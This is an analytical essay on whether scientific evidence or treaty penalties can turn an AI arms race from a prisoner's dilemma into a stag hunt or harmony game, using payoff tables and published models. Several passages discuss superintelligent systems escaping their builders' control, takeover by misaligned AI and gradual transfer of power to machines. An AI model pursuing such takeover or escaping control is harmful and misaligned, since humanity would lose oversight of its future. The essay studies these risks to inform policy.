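# Can science and diplomacy change how governments rank outcomes?

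## How governments rank outcomes, and what would count as a change

Two governments can each prefer to press ahead with something dangerous whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Scholars of international relations have long described arms races this way, and many people now describe the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence similarly. Whether governments can avoid this outcome depends partly on their preference orderings, or rankings, of the possible outcomes from best to worst. If science or diplomacy can change those rankings, both governments may keep holding back voluntarily.

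There are roughly four views on whether science and diplomacy can change how governments rank outcomes. Some people think better knowledge of the danger changes the ranking, because a government that understands where racing leads will stop wanting to race. Others look to diplomacy, which can reward restraint and penalise racing until governments prefer restraint. Sceptics say information rarely changes strategic behaviour and can make a race worse, for instance when each side learns how much there is to win. The most pessimistic view is that governments will reject the science when they dislike its conclusion.

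### Four games

Suppose two governments each choose once between racing and holding back. Each government then faces four possible outcomes: mutual restraint, a mutual race, racing alone, and holding back alone. It could rank these in twenty-four ways, but most of the argument concerns cases where both governments share one of the four rankings below. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither government would gain by changing only its own choice.

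| Game | Each government's order, from best to worst | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | racing alone, mutual restraint, mutual race, restraint against a racer | mutual race |
| Stag hunt | mutual restraint, racing alone, mutual race, restraint against a racer | mutual restraint or mutual race |
| Harmony game | mutual restraint, racing alone, restraint against a racer, mutual race | mutual restraint |
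| Deadlock | racing alone, mutual race, mutual restraint, restraint against a racer | mutual race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and prefers a mutual race to being the only one to hold back. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for a government whatever its rival does. Both governments reason this way, so both race and get their third-best outcome, although both would have got their second-best by holding back together.

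The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) retells it: hunters surround a stag and will all eat well if everyone stays in place, but a hunter who chases a passing rabbit gets a light meal and leaves the others with nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to the rabbit, and leaves only if he fears that someone else is about to. The players lack assurance, that is, good reason to believe that the other side will continue to show restraint.

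Harmony and deadlock get less attention because they give governments little reason to negotiate. Oye's example of harmony is a government of convinced free traders, who think open markets are best for their country even if every other country closes its own, and so need no treaty. His example of deadlock is a Soviet Union and a United States that both prefer an arms race to arms control, so neither would find a treaty worthwhile.

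Two quantities, which Clifton (2020) calls greed and fear in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, help tell the games apart. Greed is the value of racing alone minus the value of mutual restraint, so it measures the temptation to exploit a rival who holds back. Fear is the value of a mutual race minus the value of restraint when the rival races, so it measures the reason to race in self-defence. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, only fear is positive in a stag hunt, and neither is positive in a harmony game.

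Turning a prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game takes two separate changes, which Bruns (2018) describes in *From Tragedy to Win-win* as swaps of rank. If the best and second-best outcomes trade places, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If the two worst outcomes then trade places, the stag hunt becomes a harmony game, which Bruns calls Concord. Anyone who claims that science or diplomacy "solves" a race should say which of the two swaps it brings about, because after only the first, both sides can still race out of distrust.

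Researchers have applied more than one of these labels to the competition over AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon frame it as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, to describe a race to superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work.

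Wagner argues in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts people use them to explain. Clifton, too, points out that real states bargain over long periods, watch one another and hide what they know about their own strength and costs. The games are still useful for the narrower job of stating exactly what someone means when they say that a government's ranking changed.

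### Basic and derived preferences

A government's ranking of the four combinations depends on how it ranks final results, such as winning, losing or a disaster that ruins everyone, and on how likely it thinks each combination is to lead to each result. A basic preference is a ranking of final results that does not depend on beliefs about how likely they are. A derived preference is a ranking of courses of action, or of combinations of them, that follows from basic preferences and beliefs together.

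Decision theorists make the same distinction. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, write that on the standard theory an agent never changes its "fundamental" preferences over fully specified outcomes. It can change only its "derived" preferences over actions, after learning something about what those actions lead to. People who say that governments will never change what they want and people who say that evidence can turn a government against racing may therefore both be right, because they may be talking about different preferences.

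### A worked example

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, sets the value to a government of mutual restraint at 0, winning the race at 1, losing it at −1 and a disaster at −9. If both governments race, each is equally likely to win. Only the winner's system can cause the disaster, and it does so with probability p. The numbers are illustrative, and only their proportions matter. The arithmetic is not specific to AI.

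A government that races alone then gets 1 with probability 1 − p and −9 with probability p, for an expected value of 1 − 10p. If both governments race, winning and losing cancel out on average, leaving only the risk of disaster, so the expected value is −9p. A government that holds back while its rival races gets −1 if it loses and −9 if there is a disaster, for an expected value of −1 − 8p.

| Combination | Value | At a 5% chance of disaster | At a 20% chance of disaster |
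|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 1 − 10p | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Mutual restraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual race | −9p | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Restraint against a racer | −1 − 8p | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5%, the government ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it ranks racing alone below mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt. The ranking changed only because the government's estimate of one probability changed. It still wants to win, and dreads losing and disaster, exactly as much as before.

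The point at which the game switches is the crossover probability, the chance of disaster above which racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint. Write W for the value of winning and D for the value of disaster, which is negative. Racing alone is worth (1 − p)W + pD, and mutual restraint is worth 0. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

p = W / (W + |D|)

which is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, in the example. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover would fall to 1%.

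The value of losing does not appear in the formula, which is a little surprising because the usual argument for racing is that losing would be terrible. A worse loss makes restraint riskier, but it does not turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% chance of disaster, a government in the example should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will too, since at 44% the two choices have equal expected value. If losing is worth −5 instead of −1, the figure rises to about 71%. It also rises when disaster is less likely. With losing at −1 and a 12% chance of disaster, barely past the threshold for a stag hunt, the government needs to be about 81% sure that its rival will hold back. Crossing that threshold therefore makes stable restraint possible, but does not make it likely.

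In the example, greed (the temptation to exploit the rival) equals 1 − 10p, and fear (the motive to race in self-defence) equals 1 − p, so each extra percentage point of danger reduces greed ten times as much as fear. As the danger rises from 5% to 20%, greed falls from 0.5 to −1.0, while fear falls only from 0.95 to 0.8. Knowledge of this kind of danger can therefore remove greed as a reason to race, but it does little to reduce fear.

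This depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can do harm, so a government gains no safety by holding back once its rival is racing. A discussion beneath *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers what happens without that assumption. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both racers' systems get built and each has an independent 20% chance of causing the disaster. A mutual race then carries a 36% chance of disaster and is worth −3.24, which is worse than the −2.6 from holding back against a racer. Each government now does better by holding back whatever its rival does, which turns the stag hunt into a harmony game. Whether a danger adds up in this way is a factual question about the technology, and it may matter as much as the size of the danger.

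A government's ranking also depends on its starting position. If it gives itself an 80% chance of winning a mutual race, and the chance of disaster is 5%, it would value that race at 0.12, which is higher than its value for mutual restraint. Its ranking is then that of deadlock, and it has no reason to want a treaty even though it accepts the same risk estimate as its rival.

### Three ways for a ranking to change

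In the example, the ranking changed because of new beliefs about consequences. Governments sometimes try to change each other's beliefs in this way. Oye mentions that American negotiators in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. A belief can change a ranking even if it is incorrect because, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out, decisions depend on how the players perceive the danger.

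New payoffs can also change how governments rank the combinations of choices, even if their beliefs stay the same. In the 5% case, if each government receives a benefit worth 0.6 for as long as both hold back, mutual restraint is worth more than the 0.5 from racing alone. The game is then a stag hunt, although neither government has revised its estimate of the danger. Their basic preferences haven't changed either, because each still ranks winning, losing and disaster as it did before. The benefit has changed only what mutual restraint leads to.

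The remaining possibility is that a government's basic values change. For example, it might come to rank dominating its rival below living alongside it. Winning would then be worth less than 0, and racing alone would be worse than mutual restraint even if it carried no risk. Oye allows for something like this when he writes that states may internalise the norms of an international regime, meaning that they come to value for their own sake norms they first accepted as rules.

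How often fundamental preferences change is disputed. Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change* that they sometimes do, but take seriously the traditional reply that, despite appearances, only our information about the world ever changes. Dietrich and List offer an intermediate model, in which an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the options are salient to it. Someone who has suffered from gallstones, for example, may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. The agent's attention shifts, but the way it weighs properties against each other stays fixed. If governments are at all like this, a vivid scientific report could change what they want without giving them any new information. It would be hard to say whether their beliefs or their values had changed, and the historical record will often not settle the question.

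### Why conduct alone does not reveal a ranking

A government's decision whether to race reflects what it expects its rival to do as well as how it ranks the outcomes, because which of the four combinations results depends on both governments. This makes it hard to infer the ranking from the government's actions alone, as revealed preference theory in economics would. Strohmaier and Messerli describe that theory as the assumption that an agent strictly prefers one alternative to another if and only if it never chooses the other when both are available.

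A government that believes in a 20% chance of disaster should hold back if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to do the same, but race if it thinks the likelihood is 30%. If its estimate fell from 60% to 30%, an observer would see its policy reverse, although its ranking of outcomes had stayed the same. A government's ranking can also change without changing its policy. If one government comes to believe in the 20% chance while its rival still believes in 5%, racing remains the rival's dominant strategy. The persuaded government's best reply is to race as well (−1.8 against −2.6 for holding back), so it acts as before even though its ranking has changed completely.

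Restraint is equally ambiguous as evidence that a government's ranking has changed. A government may hold back because another state pays or threatens it, and stop holding back once the payments or threats end. It may also hold back because it expects to face the same rival many times and fears later retaliation. Oye treats this expectation as a separate cause of cooperation that works even when each round is a prisoner's dilemma. Or new leaders may have replaced the old ones. In that case the state's ranking did change, but possibly without anyone changing their mind, and scientists or diplomats should be credited only if there is evidence that they helped bring about the change of leaders.

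Some cases of cooperation or conflict need no special explanation. Oye passes on Wagner's warning to consider the simple possibilities first, just as medical students are taught to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats. States that cooperate may have had nothing to gain by racing, and states in conflict may have had no common interest.

### Four kinds of evidence

What officials said in private is the closest thing to direct evidence of how a government ranks outcomes. Governments use public statements to influence rivals, so they have reason to sound alarmed when they want a rival to hold back, or indifferent when they want concessions. Clifton, following the political scientist James Fearon, counts such incentives to misrepresent private information among the standard explanations of why rational states go to war. Minutes, diaries and internal memoranda suffer less from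 this problem, and they are most useful when they show an official connecting an estimate of the danger to a conclusion about policy before the policy changed. But officials also posture for their colleagues, and these records tend to become available only decades later.

When judging whether a government's ranking of outcomes has changed, it helps to know whether the government gave up anything it wanted. A government could renounce a weapon it could not have built, or a chemical its firms had already stopped selling, whatever its ranking. In the example, a government that keeps to mutual restraint at a 5% chance of disaster forgoes the extra 0.5 it could have had by racing alone, and an observer who knew that would have reason to look for a change. Any payment the government received must first be subtracted from what it gave up.

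How a government acts when its rival does not reciprocate is the most demanding test of whether its ranking has changed, but the result is easy to misread. A government that keeps holding back while its rival races is behaving as the harmony game predicts, and unless it was paid or forced to do so, that is strong evidence of a change. A government that resumes racing in reply may still have changed its ranking, because racing is the sensible response to a racing rival in a stag hunt. A stag hunt can be told from a prisoner's dilemma by what the government does when its rival is plainly holding back and it could get ahead by racing. If it races then, it still ranks getting ahead above mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

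Checking whether restraint persists after pressure or payment ends helps to separate changed payoffs from changed beliefs or values. If a government starts racing again when a subsidy stops, the subsidy was sustaining its restraint. If restraint continues, the government may have changed its beliefs or values. But its payoffs may instead have changed for good, because factories have been converted, laboratories have closed, and an industry that profits from the alternative now lobbies to keep the rules. Persistence under new leaders, especially those who came to power opposing the old ones, is stronger evidence than persistence under the leaders who signed the agreement, because the new leaders aren't defending their own decision.

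## The case that knowledge of a shared danger changes the ranking

People who think science can stop a race usually expect it to change governments' derived preferences, not their basic ones. For this to work, governments must believe the experts, and the danger must be large enough to outweigh the prize. Political scientists have studied how experts gain influence over governments, and researchers working on superintelligence have recently examined how large the danger would need to be.

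### How experts shape what governments want

Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, asks how officials work out their country's interests when they don't understand the problem. Officials can only partly estimate the consequences of some policies, and success may depend on what other states choose to do. Haas's examples include averting nuclear destruction and responding to a suspected threat to the ozone layer. Faced with this uncertainty, officials look for advice. They need to know how the process behind the problem works, what else it affects, and what would probably follow from each course of action.

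Specialists who can supply such an account gain influence as demand for it grows. Haas calls a network of these specialists an epistemic community. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project.

The experts may tell officials directly what their country's interests are, or they may explain which features of the problem matter and let officials draw the conclusion. For example, a minister who learns that a gas released in any country harms people in all of them can work out that protecting the companies that make it harms people at home. Officials who have changed their minds may then persuade other governments. Experts who take posts in ministries and international secretariats can build their views into institutions, so that cooperation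 continues after the balance of power that first supported it has shifted.

Haas offers this theory as a supplement to those based on power. He assumes that governments want to reduce their uncertainty as well as gain power and wealth, and he accepts that the distribution of power limits how far states act on experts' preferences. He bases this partly on John Ikenberry's study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. A race for military supremacy involves intense political conflict, so the theory offers less hope there than for technical matters such as banking rules.

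### Why the winner might lose too

The first state to build superintelligence could lose control of it, so coming first may not be a victory. Katzke and Futerman use this argument against people who want the United States to race. Advocates of racing assume that the first state with a superintelligent system would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, and infer that a race would be extremely dangerous even for the state that was winning it.

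One danger is war. If a superintelligent system could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded. A rival that could keep pace by stealing the leader's research would have less reason to attack, but then the leader would have no reason to race. Another danger is loss of control. A system that could overwhelm any army would also threaten the state that built it. To get that far ahead, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, so an American project might destroy the democracy it set out to defend.

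Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races.

This ranking depends heavily on the assumption of defensive realism, a theory in which states seek survival and security above all and have no independent desire for dominance. Such a state gains little from supremacy if mutual restraint already keeps it safe. The value of winning in the crossover formula is then close to zero, so even a small chance of disaster makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint. A government that prized supremacy for its own sake would need much stronger evidence of danger before it changed its ranking. In this version of the argument, much of the effect that people might credit to science comes from the assumption about what states want.

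*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares loss of control with the dangers of earlier arms races. States have long had to worry that a rival would overtake them or that the race would start a war, but never that they would lose control of humanity's future to agents more intelligent than they are. Fear of losing control matters for the ranking because it gives even the leading state a reason to slow down, whereas fear of being overtaken is a reason to speed up.

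In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the same ranking as Katzke and Futerman, but their argument depends on more than the danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs they attribute to advocates of racing and revise them three times. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

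| Stage of the argument | Mutual restraint | Racing alone | Mutual race | Restraint against a racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers they count include a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascade of smaller social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. These rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives a government little reason to dismiss the others. But subtracting these dangers from the value of a mutual race leaves a prisoner's dilemma, because each government still ranks racing alone first.

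They then question whether the winner could dominate anyone, since a small lead may not be enough and rivals can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. This lowers the payoff from racing alone to that of mutual restraint. Racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only after they raise the payoff from mutual restraint, arguing that cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would reduce the risks. On these numbers, knowledge of the danger isn't enough to change the ranking without diplomacy.

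They may have conceded more than they needed to. They subtract the dangers only from the value of a mutual race, although an AI system with the wrong goals would also threaten a state that raced alone. If they had also subtracted two units from the value of racing alone, the first revision would have produced the stag hunt.

### How bad a disaster would have to be

Roussel and colleagues replace these illustrative rankings with a formula for how bad a disaster must be before the game changes. Their May 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Leonard Dung is also a co-author, so these papers are not independent. Anyone can check the algebra, but the choice of assumptions deserves some scrutiny.

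Each of two governments either pauses, which the model treats as perfectly safe, or races, which brings a 15% chance of disaster if that government wins. Its safety level s is therefore 1 or 0.85. Four other quantities determine the payoffs:

- The capability gap is how far one government is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. (In the crossover formula, W stood for the value of winning.)
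- C is the cost of disaster, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins. A low σ means that a small advantage is nearly decisive.

If t is the rival's safety level, a government's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

The left-hand term covers what happens when the government wins, either safely or disastrously. The right-hand term covers what happens when its rival wins, and the government either gets the payoff for losing safely or suffers the rival's disaster. As in the earlier worked example, only the winner's system can do harm.

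Racing also makes a government more likely to win. Against a rival that pauses, it multiplies the odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Suppose the governments are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and σ is 0.1. Then B is 1.5 and e^B is about 4.48, so a government that races alone wins about 82% of the time and its rival 18%. If both do the same thing, each wins half the time. Putting these chances into the formula gives a value for each combination of choices.

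| Combination | Value | If C = 1 | If C = 5 | If C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 0.695 − 0.1226C | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Mutual restraint | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mutual race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| Restraint against a racer | 0.182 − 0.1226C | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

Mutual restraint is stable when racing alone is worth no more than 0.5, the payoff from mutual restraint. Setting 0.695 − 0.1226C equal to 0.5 gives C ≈ 1.6, so a disaster has to be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For restraint to be best whatever the rival does, it must also beat racing when the rival races. Setting 0.182 − 0.1226C equal to 0.425 − 0.15C gives C ≈ 8.9. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 1.6, a stag hunt between 1.6 and 8.9, and a harmony game above 8.9.

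The two thresholds are far apart because a government that holds back while its rival races reduces the chance of disaster only slightly. If both race, the chance of disaster is 15%. If one holds back, the racer wins 82% of the time, and each win carries a 15% risk of disaster, so the overall chance is still 12.3%. Holding back also lowers a government's own chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

With other values for the winner's advantage, uncertainty and capability, the same steps give the general conditions. Write L for a government's chance of losing when both sides do the same thing. Mutual restraint is stable for that government if

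C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × L − 1

and restraint is its best choice even against a racer if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

A smaller prize lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7. Greater technological uncertainty also lowers them, because speed then has less effect on who wins. Doubling σ to 0.2 brings them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as being about whether superintelligence is possible at all. That description doesn't quite fit the formula, in which the two governments' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds.

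The results fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a mutual race. Trust is a stag hunt, and in Safe Harmony both governments pause. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one government is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both did the same thing, and disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does better to pause even if its rival races, because it is still likely to win and would rather win safely. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a leader that has paused, and that gain is worth the risk even though it has the same estimate of the danger as the leader.

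In this model, science could change how governments rank outcomes by changing their estimate of the risk. If researchers convinced both governments that racing carries a 30% chance of disaster, with no change in the speed it brings, the thresholds would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.3 and 3.1. Governments that rate the harm of disaster at 5 would then move from a stag hunt to a harmony game because of the evidence alone.

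However, this result depends on holding speed fixed. Roussel and colleagues define B so that a government becomes faster with every point of safety it gives up. If the risk doubled because governments were taking bigger shortcuts, the threshold for stable mutual restraint would still fall, to about 0.6, but the threshold for holding back against a racer would rise to about 21. Learning that existing methods are more dangerous than people thought therefore favours restraint more clearly than learning that a riskier, faster method exists.

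Mutual restraint in this model is also milder than a permanent ban. It is worth 0.5 to each government because one of the two eventually wins safely, and each has an even chance of being the winner. The calculation therefore supports a pause that leads to safe development more directly than it supports an agreement never to build the technology.

### When players can watch and respond

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each government chooses once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two players that can change speed at any moment and react to each other. The players are profit-maximising firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

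Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Once that firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may grow as the gap widens. A firm's own progress increases its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress reduces them at the lower rate β. Instead of racing, the firms can do what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, which means advancing together no faster than safety research.

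The paper compares different patterns of risk by converting each into an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line as valuable as it is under that pattern. When firms' strategies are based only on their current capabilities and the state of safety research, the possible equilibria depend on which of three ranges the effective hazard falls in.

| Effective hazard | What survives | Closest simple game |
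|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Deadlock |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | Stag hunt |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Harmony game |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race, net of what each loses from the other's progress. If the hazard is smaller than this, both firms prefer the race. The upper cutoff is what a leading firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It is higher than the lower cutoff because the rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not it slows down. Slowing down for a while against a rival that never will is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff.

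Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead can slow to the pace of safety research and let its rival catch up. If both then keep to that pace, they stay safe permanently. But if the rival will race forever, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing straight away. That difference is enough to keep the race going.

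The prisoner's dilemma does not appear in the table because these firms see each other's progress immediately and can respond. It appears when they can hide what they have built. Suppose a new system becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices, and the lead lasts even if the rival races in reply. In the middle range, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. If the delay is longer, both firms would still be better off if both paced, but each gains by cheating.

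Openness helps only in that middle range. When the danger is small, no amount of openness makes pacing stable. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can remain stable however long the delay is, but joint racing is also an equilibrium in the version of the game with hidden capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators see their unreleased systems.

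Governments differ from these firms in ways that could make pacing easier or harder. The firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to society, as a government presumably would. But a government may fear that losing the race would mean conquest. The model includes no such threat, because a rival's lead reduces a firm's profits gradually and never destroys the firm.

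### Where the estimate of danger comes from

These models take an estimate of the danger as given and work out what follows from it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know exactly how the hazard depends on their progress. Roussel and colleagues treat how bad a disaster would be as an objective fact that both governments share, and they base their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. In the figures they cite, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5%. At a 15% risk, mutual restraint is stable once a disaster is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If racing brought the same speed but carried only a 1% risk, the disaster would have to be about 38 times as bad.

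The argument can survive a low estimate, since a government might well think extinction is more than 38 times as bad as winning is good. But officials would then be acting on a small probability that experts dispute. Haas's theory describes specialists who share beliefs about causes, and it isn't clear that AI specialists share them. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

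Katzke and Futerman reply that their argument doesn't need an agreed probability. They say that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would defeat every army has already accepted that losing control of it would be catastrophic. This is persuasive about how bad losing control would be, but less so about how likely it is. They do argue that a decisive advantage would require very fast progress, which makes control harder. Still, a government could believe without contradiction that a system will be immensely powerful and that its own engineers can control it.

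Roussel and colleagues concede that they leave beliefs out, and propose a later model in which each government has its own estimate of the cost. They expect differences between these estimates to affect whether a moratorium is rational. Such a difference mattered in the earlier worked example, where both governments still raced when only one was persuaded. They also argue that governments increasingly perceive the risk, which has to be tested against what those governments have done.

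### What each side believes about the other

Even if both governments accept the same alarming estimate, racing each other is still an equilibrium in a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control of it, but thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese supremacy as bad as a loss of control, it will go ahead even though it fully understands the danger.

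They answer that the 20% depends on what China expects, and that each side needs less confidence in the other than people suppose. On their illustrative payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. Even very imperfect verification could then be good enough. They expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would probably need enormous data centres that other states could observe.

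However, the 11% depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. The final payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table would require 33% if they were read as amounts and not just a ranking. In Roussel and colleagues' model with equal capability, the figure is about 20% when disaster is five times as bad as winning is good, and 79% when it is twice as bad. As in the earlier worked example, governments need less trust when the danger is greater, but they would have to be quite alarmed for weak trust to be enough.

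Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a government's own conduct affects its rival's. If the government races, the rival will see a need to race to protect itself. Restraint makes a race less likely and leaves time for cooperation or deterrence. In 2025, they also argued that states were not yet in a race to AGI, so treating a race as inevitable could help start one.

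Governments in a stag hunt lack knowledge of each other's intentions, and Haas explicitly excludes guesses about intentions from the information that epistemic communities supply. Experts might still provide some of this knowledge indirectly. When the same international network advises both governments, each has some reason to think that the other has heard the same warning. Each must still judge whether officials in the other government believed the warning, and whether those officials make the decisions.

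## The case that diplomacy changes the ranking by changing what each outcome pays

A treaty can stop a race between governments that disagree about the danger, as long as it makes racing worse for each of them than holding back. The economist Scott Barrett explains the success and failure of environmental treaties this way in *Environment and Statecraft*. He argues that sovereign states usually care only about their own interests, so they must change their incentives until cooperating serves those interests. He thinks a few treaties manage this, while most hardly change what states do.

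A treaty has to attract members, get them to comply, and require a substantial change in behaviour. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett points out that a treaty can easily do one or two of these by giving up on the rest. Almost every country belongs to the UN's framework convention on climate change, and compliance is perfect, because the convention doesn't require anyone to cut emissions. Fixing one weakness also tends to create another. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' emissions, Canada and Japan would ratify only with more generous credit for the carbon their land absorbs. The concession kept them in the treaty but reduced what the treaty achieved.

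### How large a penalty would have to be

In the worked example at a 5% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint 0, so each government is tempted to race. Suppose a treaty penalizes any government that races. The table shows the effect of a penalty of 0.6, a penalty of 1, and a penalty of 1 that applies only to a government that races alone.

| Combination | No penalty | 0.6 on any racer | 1 on any racer | 1 on a lone racer only |
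|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mutual restraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual race | −0.45 | −1.05 | −1.45 | −0.45 |
| Restraint against a racer | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Equilibrium | mutual race | restraint or race | mutual restraint | restraint or race |

Any penalty above 0.5 makes mutual restraint stable, because racing alone is then worth less than 0. Restraint is best whatever the rival does only if the penalty exceeds 0.95, the difference between −0.45 and −1.4. If the penalty is between 0.5 and 0.95, the game is a stag hunt, and a government still needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. With a penalty of 0.6, it should hold back only if it is at least 78% sure that the rival will too, but with a penalty of 0.8, 33% is enough.

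These penalties are large, since winning the race is worth only 1, but they would be smaller if governments were more worried. The two thresholds are the greed and fear of the earlier example, so at a 9% chance of disaster, a penalty just above 0.1 would make mutual restraint stable. Making restraint the best response to a government that races would still take a penalty above 0.91. Diplomacy can therefore work on governments that doubt the science, but it has to offer or threaten much more than it would if they were worried.

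### Who would impose it

Barrett's example of a penalty that worked is a dispute over tariffs the United States imposed on imported steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled the tariffs illegal. WTO rules allowed the European Union (EU) to retaliate, and it prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to begin. The penalty worked because the EU had a reason to impose it and the United States had a reason to avoid it.

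The Kyoto penalty lacked both features. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but the country had to agree to its limit for that period. It could hold out for a generous limit or miss the target again. Other members could also suspend its right to trade emission permits, but some of them would lose money by doing so. For instance, suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits for buyers.

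An arms race has a version of the same problem. If one government races alone, its rival has been wronged and may retaliate, but when both race, neither has much reason to enforce a rule it is breaking. As the last column of the table shows, if the penalty lapses when both race, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however heavy the penalty on a lone racer. Other states could enforce the rule, but they may be weaker than either racer. Enforcement would also have to come before the race is won, because nobody could penalize a winner whose new technology had made it militarily dominant.

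Heavier penalties don't necessarily help. Barrett notes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, because the states that impose them may suffer too. He also warns that countries may see harsh trade restrictions as illegitimate and respond with a trade war.

### Payments, linkage and minimum participation

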